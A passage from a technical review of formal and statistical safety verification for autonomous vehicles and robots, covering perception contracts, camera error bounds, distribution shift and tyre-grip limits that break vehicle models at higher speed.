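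Rahaman and colleagues link the shift to a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from various conditions, use it to generate new calibration data for the density the vehicle currently observes, and enlarge the resulting limits to allow for the model's errors. In a traffic simulator, an earlier planner calibrated only on the original data violated safety more often than theirs did. For corridors, someone could measure the observed quantity with a tape measure. But the method requires a bound on the generative model's error, and it misses any change that the observed quantity doesn't reflect.

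A team could also collect data in the new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) does this for a model that gives each transition probability as a range instead of an exact value. New runs show how likely it is that the new environment's probabilities lie within the old ranges. If they do, the old safety guarantee applies there too. But if the team only wants to limit the crash rate, 300 crash-free tracks from the new source establish the 1% limit without relying on the old source.

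Real data are expensive, but simulated runs can be a poor substitute. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested a failure predictor built only from simulation on an F1TENTH car following a racing line. Adding a limited number of real runs raised its accuracy on the real car from 36% to 100%. For a robot arm pushing a block, accuracy rose from 11% to 89%. A thousand simulated tracks can therefore support a very precise claim about the simulator while leaving the real crash rate almost unknown.

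### Guarantees for a whole family of distributions

Instead of correcting a guarantee for one distribution, a verifier can seek one that holds for every distribution in a family. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, whose latest version dates from March 2025, use the family

(1 − α)P + αQ.

A share 1 − α of the starting states comes from a known distribution P, and the remaining share α comes from Q, which can be any distribution. If the failure probability under P is q, the failure probability for every mixture in this family is at most (1 − α)q + α, since every start from Q might fail. Dutta and colleagues try to improve on this bound by learning how performance depends on the starting state.

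Dutta and colleagues' imprecise neural network consists of three ordinary networks that predict a system's performance. The highest and lowest predictions form a range, and a wide range indicates too little data for that part of the starting set. A verification tool called Sherlock finds the state where the networks disagree most. Dutta and colleagues simulate 200 runs from around that state, retrain the networks, and repeat this 20 times. They then widen the range by λβ on each side, where β is a training setting. They prove that, for every distribution in the family, the true performance lies in the widened range with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 95% for λ = 20.

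The proof assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of a loss that already includes the worst distribution in the family. Training on 4,200 sampled runs can't ensure this, so in practice the 95% figure depends on experiments. Dutta and colleagues tested ten simulated robots with 4 to 47 state variables and measured average reward instead of crashes. They drew the starting states for the tests uniformly from the whole starting set, while those used in training were concentrated in the explored regions.

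| Method | Coverage over the ten tasks (target 95%) | Tasks below target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 91 to 100% | 6 |
| Robust conformal prediction, shift setting 0.01 | 94 to 98% | 2 |
| Robust conformal prediction, shift setting 0.02 | 95 to 99% | 0 |
| Imprecise neural network | 99 to 100% | 0 |

The imprecise network needed no estimate of the shift, but its ranges were wider than those of robust conformal prediction with setting 0.02 in seven of the ten tasks, and 35 times as wide for a simple pendulum. The test was also mild, since standard conformal prediction averaged 94.8% coverage with the shift and 94.7% in a separate test without it. The shift can therefore hardly explain why standard conformal prediction missed the target. The results show that the imprecise network is cautious, but they don't establish that it would withstand a large shift.

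*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (2026) needs even less information about the distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot assign probabilities to intervals, so a user could state that 30% of corridors are between 1.40 and 1.45 m wide without specifying how the widths are spread within that interval. The user can also leave open how far two inputs depend on each other, for example whether narrow corridors tend to have shinier walls. The method carries this uncertainty through the network layer by layer and gives lower and upper limits on the probability that the output is acceptable. These limits hold for every distribution that fits the stated information, but they cover only a single pass through the network, not the closed loop.

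## Steering and landing by camera with bounded perception error

The proofs for the racing car depend on a formula for every laser ray, and no comparable formula exists for a camera. Besides the geometry of the scene, a pixel's brightness depends on the height of the sun, worn or wet paint, shadows, dust on the lens and the camera's exposure, none of which is part of the vehicle's state or the track's dimensions.

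Verifying a range of inputs works for an uncertain position or corridor width, but it doesn't solve the problem for camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that anyone verifying the controller this way would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. Small changes to each pixel of a known image are easy to define, but they cover only noise, not skid marks or a different time of day. Images also have many inputs. If a method divides the input space into cells, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even an image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs.

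The function h(x, e) gives the perception system's output in state x and environment e, where e includes the light, the weather and anything else that affects the image. Nobody can write a formula for h, so researchers replace it with something a verifier can analyze: a neural network that generates images, a set of possible outputs for each state, or a statistical model of the errors.

### Generated images of a runway

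Katz, Corso and colleagues studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A network turns each image into estimates of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. In each time step Δt the modelled aircraft moves as follows, where v is its speed and L = 5 m is the distance between its front and rear wheels:

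p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

A generative adversarial network replaces the camera. Its generator produces images, a second network learns to tell them from the training images, and training them against each other improves both. The generator's four inputs are p, θ and two numbers, called z, that account for whatever else changes the image, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. The training set contained 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200 m stretch of runway and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

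The generator's output has the same form as the control network's input, so the two can be joined into a single network. The combined network takes four numbers and returns the estimates that determine the steering, with the pixels as one of its inner layers. Katz and colleagues divided the values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted values of z. They used these bounds to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next.

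The proof shows that the modelled aircraft stays on the 20 m wide runway from any starting position across it if its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for some states near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards. For starting headings within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a region near the centre line, and the aircraft then stays there. The proof allows z to take any permitted value at every step, so it also covers images that change abruptly as the aircraft moves.

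However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also trained a generator that produced almost only views between two dashes. A proof based on that generator could have succeeded without covering the dashes. They instead used a small network trained to imitate a larger, better generator, and restricted each value of z to between −0.8 and 0.8 because images at the edges of the original range contained artefacts.

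To measure what the generator misses, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. By this measure, the chosen generator was better than the one that left out the dashes, but it is unlikely to match any image exactly. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore does not cover even most of the training images. To cover them, it would have to include every image within a certain distance of a generated one, and they leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work. The measurement uses images from the same stretch of runway, so it gives no information about another runway, or about this one at dusk.

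### Perception contracts

A verifier can ignore images if it is given the set of position estimates that the perception system might produce. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign specifies this set with perception contracts. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a landing aircraft and a racing drone.

A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible reports. It refers to a starting set X₀, a larger set of states X, a set of environments E, and a requirement R, which is the set of states the vehicle must stay in. It has to meet two conditions:

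- Conformance: for every state x in X and every environment e in E, the report h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: a vehicle that starts in X₀ never leaves R, even if at every step the perception system may report anything in M(x).

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove. If M(x) contains every possible report, any camera conforms, but the proof has to allow for the controller receiving a completely wrong position. The proof is easiest when M(x) contains only the true position, but no real camera conforms to that.

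If both conditions hold, the real vehicle stays in R, provided that X contains every state it can reach. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption is not circular, even though the proof is supposed to determine the reachable states. They say that X can be a very crude overestimate, such as a large box around the whole approach to a runway, and the proof can still establish a much stronger requirement.

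Their proof supports the better answer that it is enough for M to conform everywhere in R, which engineers choose before they know anything about the reachable states. The proof proceeds one step at a time. By correctness, every state that the model with M can reach lies in R. The vehicle starts in such a state. Whenever it is in such a state x, M conforms there, so the vehicle's report lies in M(x) and the model can also reach the vehicle's next state.

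The group used the same idea in earlier work on lane keeping, where R could be the set of states in which the car is less than half a lane width from the centre of its lane. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) report in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that the group fitted M to data as a piecewise affine function, checked correctness by program analysis, and tested conformance on recorded data.

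### Narrowing the light until a landing proof succeeds

Li and colleagues search for a range of environments in which a proof is possible, whereas the earlier contracts covered a fixed range. Their simulated aircraft descends at 3 degrees and 10 m/s, starting about 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position, heading and pitch. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abort the landing.

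Two numbers describe the environment: the intensity of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of a spotlight that represents the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians relative to the runway. The normal setting is 1.0 and 0. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample states and light conditions, run the real perception code on the simulated images, and fit M to its reports. Each M(x) is a ball whose centre and radius depend on x.
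2. Compute the reachable set with M in place of the camera. If it always lies within R, the proof is complete.
3. If the whole reachable set is outside R at some time, return those starting states and light conditions as a counterexample.
4. If only part of it is outside R, split the starting set, remove light conditions with large perception errors, and return to the first step. The normal setting always stays in.

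Since no finite sample can establish full conformance, Li and colleagues aimed for at least 90% of reports to lie in M. If p is the true share and p̂ the share in n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a gap of 1 percentage point and δ = 0.1%, they needed about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. The inequality assumes that M was fixed before sampling, but they fitted M to the same samples, so the 90% is not strictly guaranteed.

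For starting positions in a box of 10 by 10 by 4 m, the algorithm found a proof after 12 rounds, with 92.4% of the sampled reports in M. It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed nearly normal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun's angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians, because glare hid the points on the runway. Ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6 did not cause this problem at the same sun angles, because the sun made up for the dimness. Closeness to normal conditions is therefore a poor guide to what the proof covers.

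With a larger starting box of 30 by 10 by 40 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated runs from the states and conditions it identified violated the requirement.

The published landing results cover only changes in lighting, although Li and colleagues did a similar analysis for fog and rain. Their drone study includes fog. The drone has to fly through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory, estimating its position from camera images and its recent motion. Perception was so sensitive to the conditions that they aimed for only 70% conformance. They obtained a proof after 23 rounds, for conditions close to clear air and bright light.

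| Simulated runs | Within the proven conditions | In conditions outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 30 of 30 safe | 2 of 10 safe |
| Racing drone | 20 of 20 safe | 1 of 20 safe |

The algorithm clearly separates good conditions from bad ones. But 30 safe test landings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to these landings, because it requires every report to lie in M, and about 410 of some 30,000 reports did not, or roughly 14 per landing. One landing left the computed reachable set, though not R. The theorem cannot explain why landings with such reports were safe. Perhaps the errors were too small or too brief to matter. The 90% conformance also doesn't give a probability of landing safely, since each landing involves about a thousand reports and any of them might be outside M.

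### A camera error that doubles in low sun

Suppose the racing car has a camera instead of a LiDAR and drives along a straight corridor 1.5 m wide. It must stay at least 30 cm from both walls, so it can be at most 45 cm from the centre line. The camera's estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by at most η. An estimate r therefore guarantees a safe position only if |r| + η ≤ 45 cm, so the range of estimates that guarantee safety shrinks from 90 cm to 90 cm − 2η. It is 60 cm wide for η = 15 cm and 30 cm for η = 30 cm.

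Whether the car stays safe also depends on how it steers. The steering rule from the example of the moved wall now acts on y + v instead of the true deviation y, where v is the camera's error. If the car knows its heading exactly and steers continuously, small deviations follow

dy/dt = 2.4 θ

dθ/dt = −1.67 (y + v) − 4 θ.

For a car that starts parallel to the walls, solving these equations gives

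|y(t)| ≤ w |y(0)| + (1 − w) η, with w = (1 + 2t) e^(−2t).

Because the weight w falls from 1 towards 0 over time, the car's deviation never exceeds the larger of its starting deviation and η, no matter how the error varies during the drive. If the car starts within 15 cm of the centre line and low sun doubles η from 15 to 30 cm, the limit on its deviation also rises from 15 to 30 cm.

| | Normal light | Low sun |
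|---|---|---|
| Largest camera error | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Largest report that guarantees a safe position | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| Largest true deviation with this steering rule | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Margin to the 30 cm zone along the wall | 30 cm | 15 cm |

The proof for this corridor still holds after the doubling, and the steering stays within the car's 15-degree limit. The doubling leaves less margin for other changes, and the margin reaches zero at an error of 45 cm. If one wall also moves inwards by 20 cm and the camera still guides the car along the old centre line, the proof holds in normal light but fails in low sun.

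A change in lighting could invalidate a proof for a track made of several segments, even if the walls stay the same. Suppose the next segment's proof requires the car to enter within 15 cm of the centre line. The car always does this in normal light, but in low sun it may be 30 cm off, so the segments' proofs can no longer be combined. The team would then have to exclude low sun from E or prove the next segment safe for a wider range of entry positions.

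The example also shows why the proof should include the steering. In low sun, the car may be safe but 30 cm from the centre line, and camera error may add another 30 cm, so the reported distance can reach 60 cm. A rule that stopped the car whenever the reported distance exceeded 15 cm would often stop it unnecessarily.

### Error bounds for a whole run

Using one η everywhere is needlessly conservative if the camera is accurate in most places and poor in a few. Geng and colleagues set separate bounds for different regions, as they did for the LiDAR-guided racing car. Their camera example is Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. A network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image. Geng and colleagues blurred the images, which made the errors much larger in some positions than in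 others.

For each recorded run, the method takes the largest error that occurred while the car was in region i. Conformal prediction uses these values to compute a bound η_i for the region. In a new run from the same source, the error in that region exceeds η_i with probability at most α_i. If the values of α_i add up to 5%, the probability that a run exceeds the bound in at least one region is at most 5%, so a reachable set computed with these bounds contains the car at every step with probability at least 95%. This guarantee covers a whole run, whereas the landing study's 90% applies to single reports.

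Geng and colleagues chose the region boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. It gave more weight to places the car visits often and to errors early in a run, which have more time to grow. The researchers used 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps each: 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The results below split the 5% equally among the regions and include the best result for bounds that depend on time instead of position.

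| Error bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Time-dependent | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets are about a fifth narrower than with time-dependent bounds, but the computation takes five times as long. The tool must follow a separate path whenever the reachable set overlaps two regions. With only two regions, the result is much worse than with time-dependent bounds.

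The percentages measure how often the camera errors stayed within their bounds, not how often the car drove safely, since a run could exceed a bound and still be safe. The blur was new to the perception network, but it is a limited test of transfer because the runs used to set the bounds had the same kind of blur as the test runs. If the camera images became blurrier after the bounds were set, the 95% would no longer be guaranteed.

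### Checking an old perception model in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses this problem by building a probabilistic model from data in one environment and testing whether it still fits another. In the first environment, the method divides the state space into tiles and records what the perception system reports in each. It then computes a confidence interval, such as 10 to 18%, for the probability of each possible report in each tile. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that any values within the intervals could produce.

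In the new environment, the team records more runs and counts the reports in each tile. Bayesian updating turns the counts into a distribution over the tile's report probabilities. The method draws many samples from this distribution and calculates the share that falls inside the old intervals. This share is the confidence that the old model still applies in that tile.

The main experiment uses simulated noise instead of a camera. An agent walks to a waypoint that it perceives inaccurately, in an area divided into 576 tiles, with 200 recorded reports per tile. The guaranteed probability of success ranges from 69% for the most distant starting point to 84% for the closest one tested. The guarantee is sensitive to tile size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half as wide. To create new environments, the researchers added a constant offset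 to the agent's perception and recorded 1,000 runs in each.

| Offset | Observed success rate | Confidence that the old model applies |
|---|---|---|
| None (four tests) | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method perfectly separates the unchanged environment from the changed ones, but the offsets tested are so large that counting failures would have separated them too. The researchers left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model. A team would probably most need help with such moderate changes, for example a slightly dirty lens.

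The confidence figures are medians over all the tiles, so almost half the tiles could have lower values. The paper's theorem holds only if the whole model fits, and its most conservative version uses the tile with the lowest confidence. Even that is too optimistic, because the method updates each tile independently, so the probability that all of them fit is the product of their confidences. If all 576 tiles had a confidence of 99%, the product would be only 0.3%. The figures are more useful as a warning that something has changed than as the probability that an old proof still holds.

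The paper also applies the method to Mountain Car with noisy images. The method guarantees a 99.9% chance of reaching the goal from two states in which the car is already moving fast up the final slope. The runs used to check the model had the same image noise as those used to build it, so the camera-based model has not yet been tested in a new environment.

### A new road may break the contract

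The main objection to perception contracts and statistical error bounds is that conformance is inferred from data rather than proved. A road with worn lane markings or unusual shadows might produce errors outside M, which the safety proof does not bound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes sense only if the distribution they sampled from stays the same in use.

But every proof about a real vehicle has this problem at some point. The formula for the racing car's laser rays was exact in the model but failed in a hallway with reflective surfaces. A contract at least states in advance which errors would invalidate the proof.

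A contract also makes a new road easier to check. The reachability computation depends on M but not on the camera, so it remains valid if the road has the same shape. The team only has to test whether the reports on the new road still lie in M. If 300 independent runs there contain no report outside M, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such runs will contain one, and the old proof covers the other runs. The test requires separate equipment to measure the vehicle's true position throughout every run, and the result applies only to similar light and weather.

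Engineers can also make M larger than their data require. In the corridor example, they could prove safety for errors of up to 30 cm even though they had never measured more than 15 cm, and the proof would also cover the errors caused by low sun. The extra margin helps when errors grow moderately, but it is much less useful if the network misclassifies the edge of a shadow as a lane marking, because that error could be larger than any bound for which a proof is possible.

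### Steering for the riskiest possible position

Miao and colleagues use a contract while the car is driving, to correct what the controller receives. The car doesn't know its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). It does know the report y, and can therefore use the contract in reverse:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x).

If the perception system conforms to M, the true state is one of these states. The method picks the riskiest of them that lies in R, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. For example, if the car in front could be anywhere between 18 and 25 m away, the controller brakes as if it were 18 m away.

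Miao and colleagues tested the correction in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Two widely used networks detected the vehicle and the lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and kept the original nine safe. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception. The five other kinds of weather were extreme and chosen to make perception fail, so these failure and recovery rates are not estimates for ordinary driving.

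They attribute the remaining 12 failures to states missing from M⁻¹(y). They had trained a neural network to estimate M⁻¹ from about 5,000 pairs of states and reports, and on test data its output contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Missing states are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results differ greatly between the three controllers, which all used the same perception networks and the same estimate of M⁻¹. In bad weather, the correction made all 15 scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. Given the 91.2% rate, the true state was probably also missing at some moments in the successful runs, and some controllers may have been less affected by this.

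The theorem behind the method also assumes that any command which is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough for a vehicle 18 m ahead is also enough at 25 m. The assumption can fail for steering because the lane has two edges. Suppose the camera places the racing car 10 cm right of the centre line, with an error of up to 30 cm. The car could be anywhere from 20 cm left to 40 cm right, and the riskiest position is 40 cm right, so the controller steers left. If the car is 20 cm left, this sends it towards the nearer wall.

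## The racing car at higher speed, where its vehicle model stops holding

Speeding up the verified racing car needs no change to its network, its LiDAR or the walls. In the model, raising the throttle from 16 to 29 lifts the top speed from 2.4 to 5 m/s. Dividing the bicycle model's heading equation by the speed gives the change in heading per metre travelled:

dθ/ds = tan δ / 0.45.

The modelled car's path doesn't depend on its speed, so it follows the same curve at 5 m/s as at 2.4 m/s if it steers the same way in the same places. A real car doesn't, because its tyres can produce only a limited sideways force. A verifier could correctly prove that the modelled car is safe at 5 m/s, and the real car could still slide into the outer wall at the first turn.

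### How much grip a turn needs

A car driving at speed v on a circle of radius R accelerates towards the centre at v²/R. In the bicycle model R = 0.45 / tan δ, so the tyres must supply a sideways acceleration of

a = v² tan δ / 0.45.

At the car's full steering angle of 15 degrees, the lateral acceleration needed is 3.4 m/s² at 2.4 m/s, or 0.35 times the acceleration of gravity g. At 5 m/s, roughly twice the speed, it is more than four times as large, at 14.9 m/s² or 1.5 g.

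On a flat floor, friction can supply at most about μg, where the friction coefficient μ depends on both the tyre and the floor. The car's mass cancels out. Setting the demand equal to μg gives the highest speed at which the car can hold a circle of radius R:

v_max = √(μgR).

*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) gives static friction coefficients for two sets of tyres on a car of the same type. The lower two coefficients in this table are assumed values for worn tyres or a dusty floor.

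| Friction coefficient | Tyres | Highest speed at 15 degrees | Tightest radius at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | "Turbo" | 4.1 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 0.75 | thermoplastic polyurethane | 3.5 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 0.5 | assumed | 2.9 m/s | 5.1 m |
| 0.3 | assumed | 2.2 m/s | 8.5 m |

With a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, the car would slide at full steering even at the verified speed and on a track with the same walls. Tyre wear has a milder effect because the highest speed without sliding depends on the square root of μ. Losing a fifth of the grip lowers that speed by about a tenth.

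These limits are optimistic. A tyre produces sideways force by deforming, so the wheel travels at a small angle to the direction it points in even before it slides. The no-slip assumption therefore becomes gradually less accurate as the sideways force demanded approaches the limit. Once the tyre slides, its friction usually drops.

The limits also show why the 5 m/s rule of thumb that Ivanov and colleagues cite for the kinematic model is unsafe for this car at full steering. A full-size car with a 2.7 m wheelbase turns on a radius of about 10 m at a steering angle of 15 degrees, so at 5 m/s it needs only 0.25 g of lateral acceleration. The racing car has a wheelbase a sixth as long, so it needs six times as much at the same speed and steering angle.

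If the racing car enters a turn at 5 m/s on the polyurethane tyres and steers fully, the model predicts a turning radius of 1.7 m, but the smallest radius the tyres allow is 3.4 m. If the car keeps its speed, it ends up 1.7 m closer to the outer wall than in the proof. The corridor in the earlier examples is only 1.5 m wide.

Hildisch and colleagues measured how changing tyres affects lap times on one 41 m track. A classical controller with a built-in table of tyre behaviour averaged 10.50 s per lap on the Turbo tyres and 13.45 s on the polyurethane ones, or 28% longer. A second controller, which repeatedly optimises its next few commands, took 11% longer on the polyurethane tyres. If the friction coefficient alone set the speed everywhere, both controllers would have taken √(1.01/0.75) times as long, or 16% longer. A change in the coefficient is therefore enough reason to suspect that a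 proof may not transfer to new tyres, but the coefficient alone doesn't predict how the car will drive on them.

### Adding the model's error to the proof

A proof can allow for an imperfect model by adding a disturbance w to each step:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k), with w(k) in W.

Here f gives the modelled state one control step later, and W is a bounded set given to the verifier. The reachable set must now account for every sequence of disturbances from W. If that set still avoids the walls, the real car is safe as long as the model's error stays inside W at every step.

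The steering rule from the example of the moved wall kept a car with a 1-degree steering error within 6 cm of its line. At 2.4 m/s, a disturbance that turns the car up to 0.1 radians per second faster or slower than the model predicts has about the same effect, even if it varies in the worst possible way. A proof for one corridor with 45 cm to spare on either side can easily allow for a deviation of this size.

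A proof made of segments allows less error. The five-segment proof requires the car to enter each segment within a band 8 cm wide. If a car with this steering rule had to stay within 4 cm of the middle of such a band, a heading-rate error of 0.067 radians per second, equivalent to 0.7 degrees of steering, would use up the whole allowance.

Near the grip limit, a single bound on model error for all situations becomes too large to be useful. At 5 m/s and full steering, the model turns the car at 3.0 radians per second, but the polyurethane tyres allow at most 1.5, so W must include a heading error of 1.5 radians per second. The same error then applies on the straights, where it has the effect of almost 8 degrees of unwanted steering. A bound that depends on speed and steering angle avoids this because it stays small wherever the tyres have grip to spare.

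### Fitting the bound to recorded drives

To find W, engineers compare the model with recordings. The simplest comparison, which *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses for systems whose full state can be measured, takes each recorded state and command, predicts the next state without a disturbance, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement:

r(k+1) = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k)).

The paper identifies disturbance sets in this way for a cart with a pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. W must also cover errors over several steps, so the method does not guarantee the smallest possible set.

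Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich bases the fit on reachset conformance, the requirement that the model's reachable set contain everything the real system does. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, define a test case as a starting state, a series of commands and the measured output. For each test case, they compute the model's reachable set under the same commands, then look for the model parameters and disturbance set that make these reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every measurement inside. For linear systems, they subtract the model's disturbance-free prediction from each measurement. They can then use one set of deviations for all test cases, which makes the optimisation much faster.

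Suppose, for example, that the real car's heading differs from the model's by 0.004, 0.012 and 0.015 radians after one, two and three steps of 0.1 seconds. If the model's heading rate may be wrong by up to w, the model allows heading differences of up to 0.1w, 0.2w and 0.3w. To cover the three measured differences, w must be at least 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, so the smallest w that satisfies reachset conformance is 0.06 radians per second.

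But between the first and second steps the difference grew by 0.008 radians, which requires an error of 0.08. With w = 0.06, the model can reach each recorded heading at the right time, but it can't reach all of them in a single run. Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that a model need not reproduce whole runs, since this allows simpler models. For a car that reacts to its own heading at every step, 0.08 is the safer choice. With 0.06, the car's controller might receive a series of readings that the model can't produce, and respond with a series of commands that the proof doesn't cover.

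Where the uncertainty enters the model also matters. Lützow and Althoff compared a method that fits uncertainty wherever it acts in the system with one that only adds an error to the output. Over four simulated systems, the first method's reachable sets were on average as small as those of the true model, while the second's were 88% larger. For one of the nonlinear systems, some models from the second method failed to contain new measurements. A car's grip error grows as it corners harder, so an error term that ignores cornering is likely to fit that error badly.

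### Why recordings from one floor do not cover another

Suppose the tyres have a friction coefficient of 1.01 on one floor and 0.75 on another. At 2.4 m/s the car never needs more than 0.35 g, which the tyres can supply on both floors, so recordings from the two would look much the same and a team would fit much the same W to either. At 3.8 m/s and full steering, the car would hold its line on the first floor but slide on the second. More recordings at 2.4 m/s would not reveal this difference, because the car doesn't come near either friction limit at that speed.

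More recordings from a single floor would not prove the bound for that floor either. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) gives a method for computing reachable sets that are guaranteed to contain unseen measurements. But Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* that methods of this kind mostly assume the disturbances lie in a known bounded set, and the team doesn't know that set for a new floor.

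Modares and colleagues also calculate how likely a bound that almost always holds is to fail over many steps. In their simulated system with two state variables, part of the disturbance is Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. The actual disturbance falls outside a fixed disturbance set in 0.037% of steps. The chance of this happening at least once is about 4% over 100 steps and 31% over 1,000. At the racing car's ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. Enlarging the disturbance set until this almost never happens makes the reachable set two to three times as large.

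Their solution is to state the risk openly. If the model and each step's disturbance each fall outside their sets with probability at most δ, the reachable sets contain the system throughout k steps with probability at least

1 − (k + 1)δ.

The formula doesn't require the errors to be independent. This suits a car, because a slippery patch affects many steps in a row. Keeping the total risk to 5% over the racing car's 70 steps would require a δ of about 0.07%.

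The method of Modares and colleagues starts from a deliberately large disturbance set and shrinks it as data come in. In their example, this made the final reachable set 55% smaller than without the refinement. Each new set must lie inside the previous one, so the method cannot enlarge the set if the car drives onto a floor whose disturbances lie outside the initial set. The initial set must therefore cover the most slippery floor the car will meet.

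### Measuring the gap between simulator and vehicle

Several methods measure the model's error directly and use it to design or verify the controller. In an early one, from 2023, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames expressed the gap between simulator and reality as a single number with a probabilistic guarantee. A single number is easy to add to a proof as a disturbance, but near the grip limit it is as impractical as any other constant bound.

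Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a bound γ that varies with the state and the command. For each state variable i it has to satisfy

|f̂_i(x, u) − f_i(x, u)| ≤ γ_i(x, u),

where f is a simple mathematical model and f̂ a detailed simulator. An earlier method by the same group built γ from a fixed list of functions, which gave overly cautious results if the list was poorly chosen. The newer one trains a neural network instead.

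The method samples states and commands so densely that every state lies within a distance ε_x of a sampled one and every command within ε_u. It runs model and simulator for one step from every pair and trains the network to stay above all the measured gaps. To cover the points in between, it adds a constant

L₁√(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x ε_x + L_u ε_u.

L₁ is the network's Lipschitz constant, and L_x and L_u are those of the true gap with respect to state and command.

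Sangeerth and Jagtap tested the method on a robot whose wheels let it drive in any direction. A controller designed with the simple model alone steered the simulated robot into an obstacle. After they included γ in the design, the robot avoided the obstacles and reached its target. In a second test, a simulated pendulum stayed within its permitted range only when the design included γ. Collecting the robot's data and training its networks took about a day and a half.

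With the published constants, the guarantee adds about 20 cm per step for the robot to the network's own values, which are at most 11 cm on the samples. The robot moves at most 30 cm along either axis in a step, so the guaranteed error can be as large as the movement. The guarantee also relies on L_x and L_u, which are estimated from samples. If the gap grows steeply near the point where tyres start to slide, samples taken below that point would give estimates that are much too small.

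Sliding also violates the theory's assumption that the model and simulator have the same state variables, because a sliding car has a sideways speed and a rate of rotation that the four-variable bicycle model lacks. Two cars with the same position, speed, heading and steering can therefore move differently if one is already sliding. The function γ would have to cover the worst sideways speed and rotation the car might have, or the model would need more variables.

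Both experiments compare one program with another. Sangeerth and Jagtap argue that the result also holds for a real robot if the simulator closely resembles reality, and leave tests on real robots to future work.

Parashar and colleagues used a real F1TENTH car, whose failures they predicted from a few hardware runs. It followed wave-shaped paths of different widths at target speeds between 0.5 and 6.5 m/s. Its controller was based on a bicycle model, so it ignored sideways motion. The car behaved much like the model at low speeds but slipped noticeably at high speeds, and nobody knew beforehand at what speed the slipping would begin.

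They first simulated 900 combinations of path width and speed at each of several noise levels. They then drove the real car 30 times. They spread 20 of these runs over combinations that the simulation classified as safe. They chose the other 10 one at a time, each as far as possible from earlier runs within the region that the current predictor classified as safe, to concentrate testing where an overoptimistic model would do the most damage. A run counted as a failure if a weighted sum of the car's path errors and its final distance from the goal exceeded a limit.

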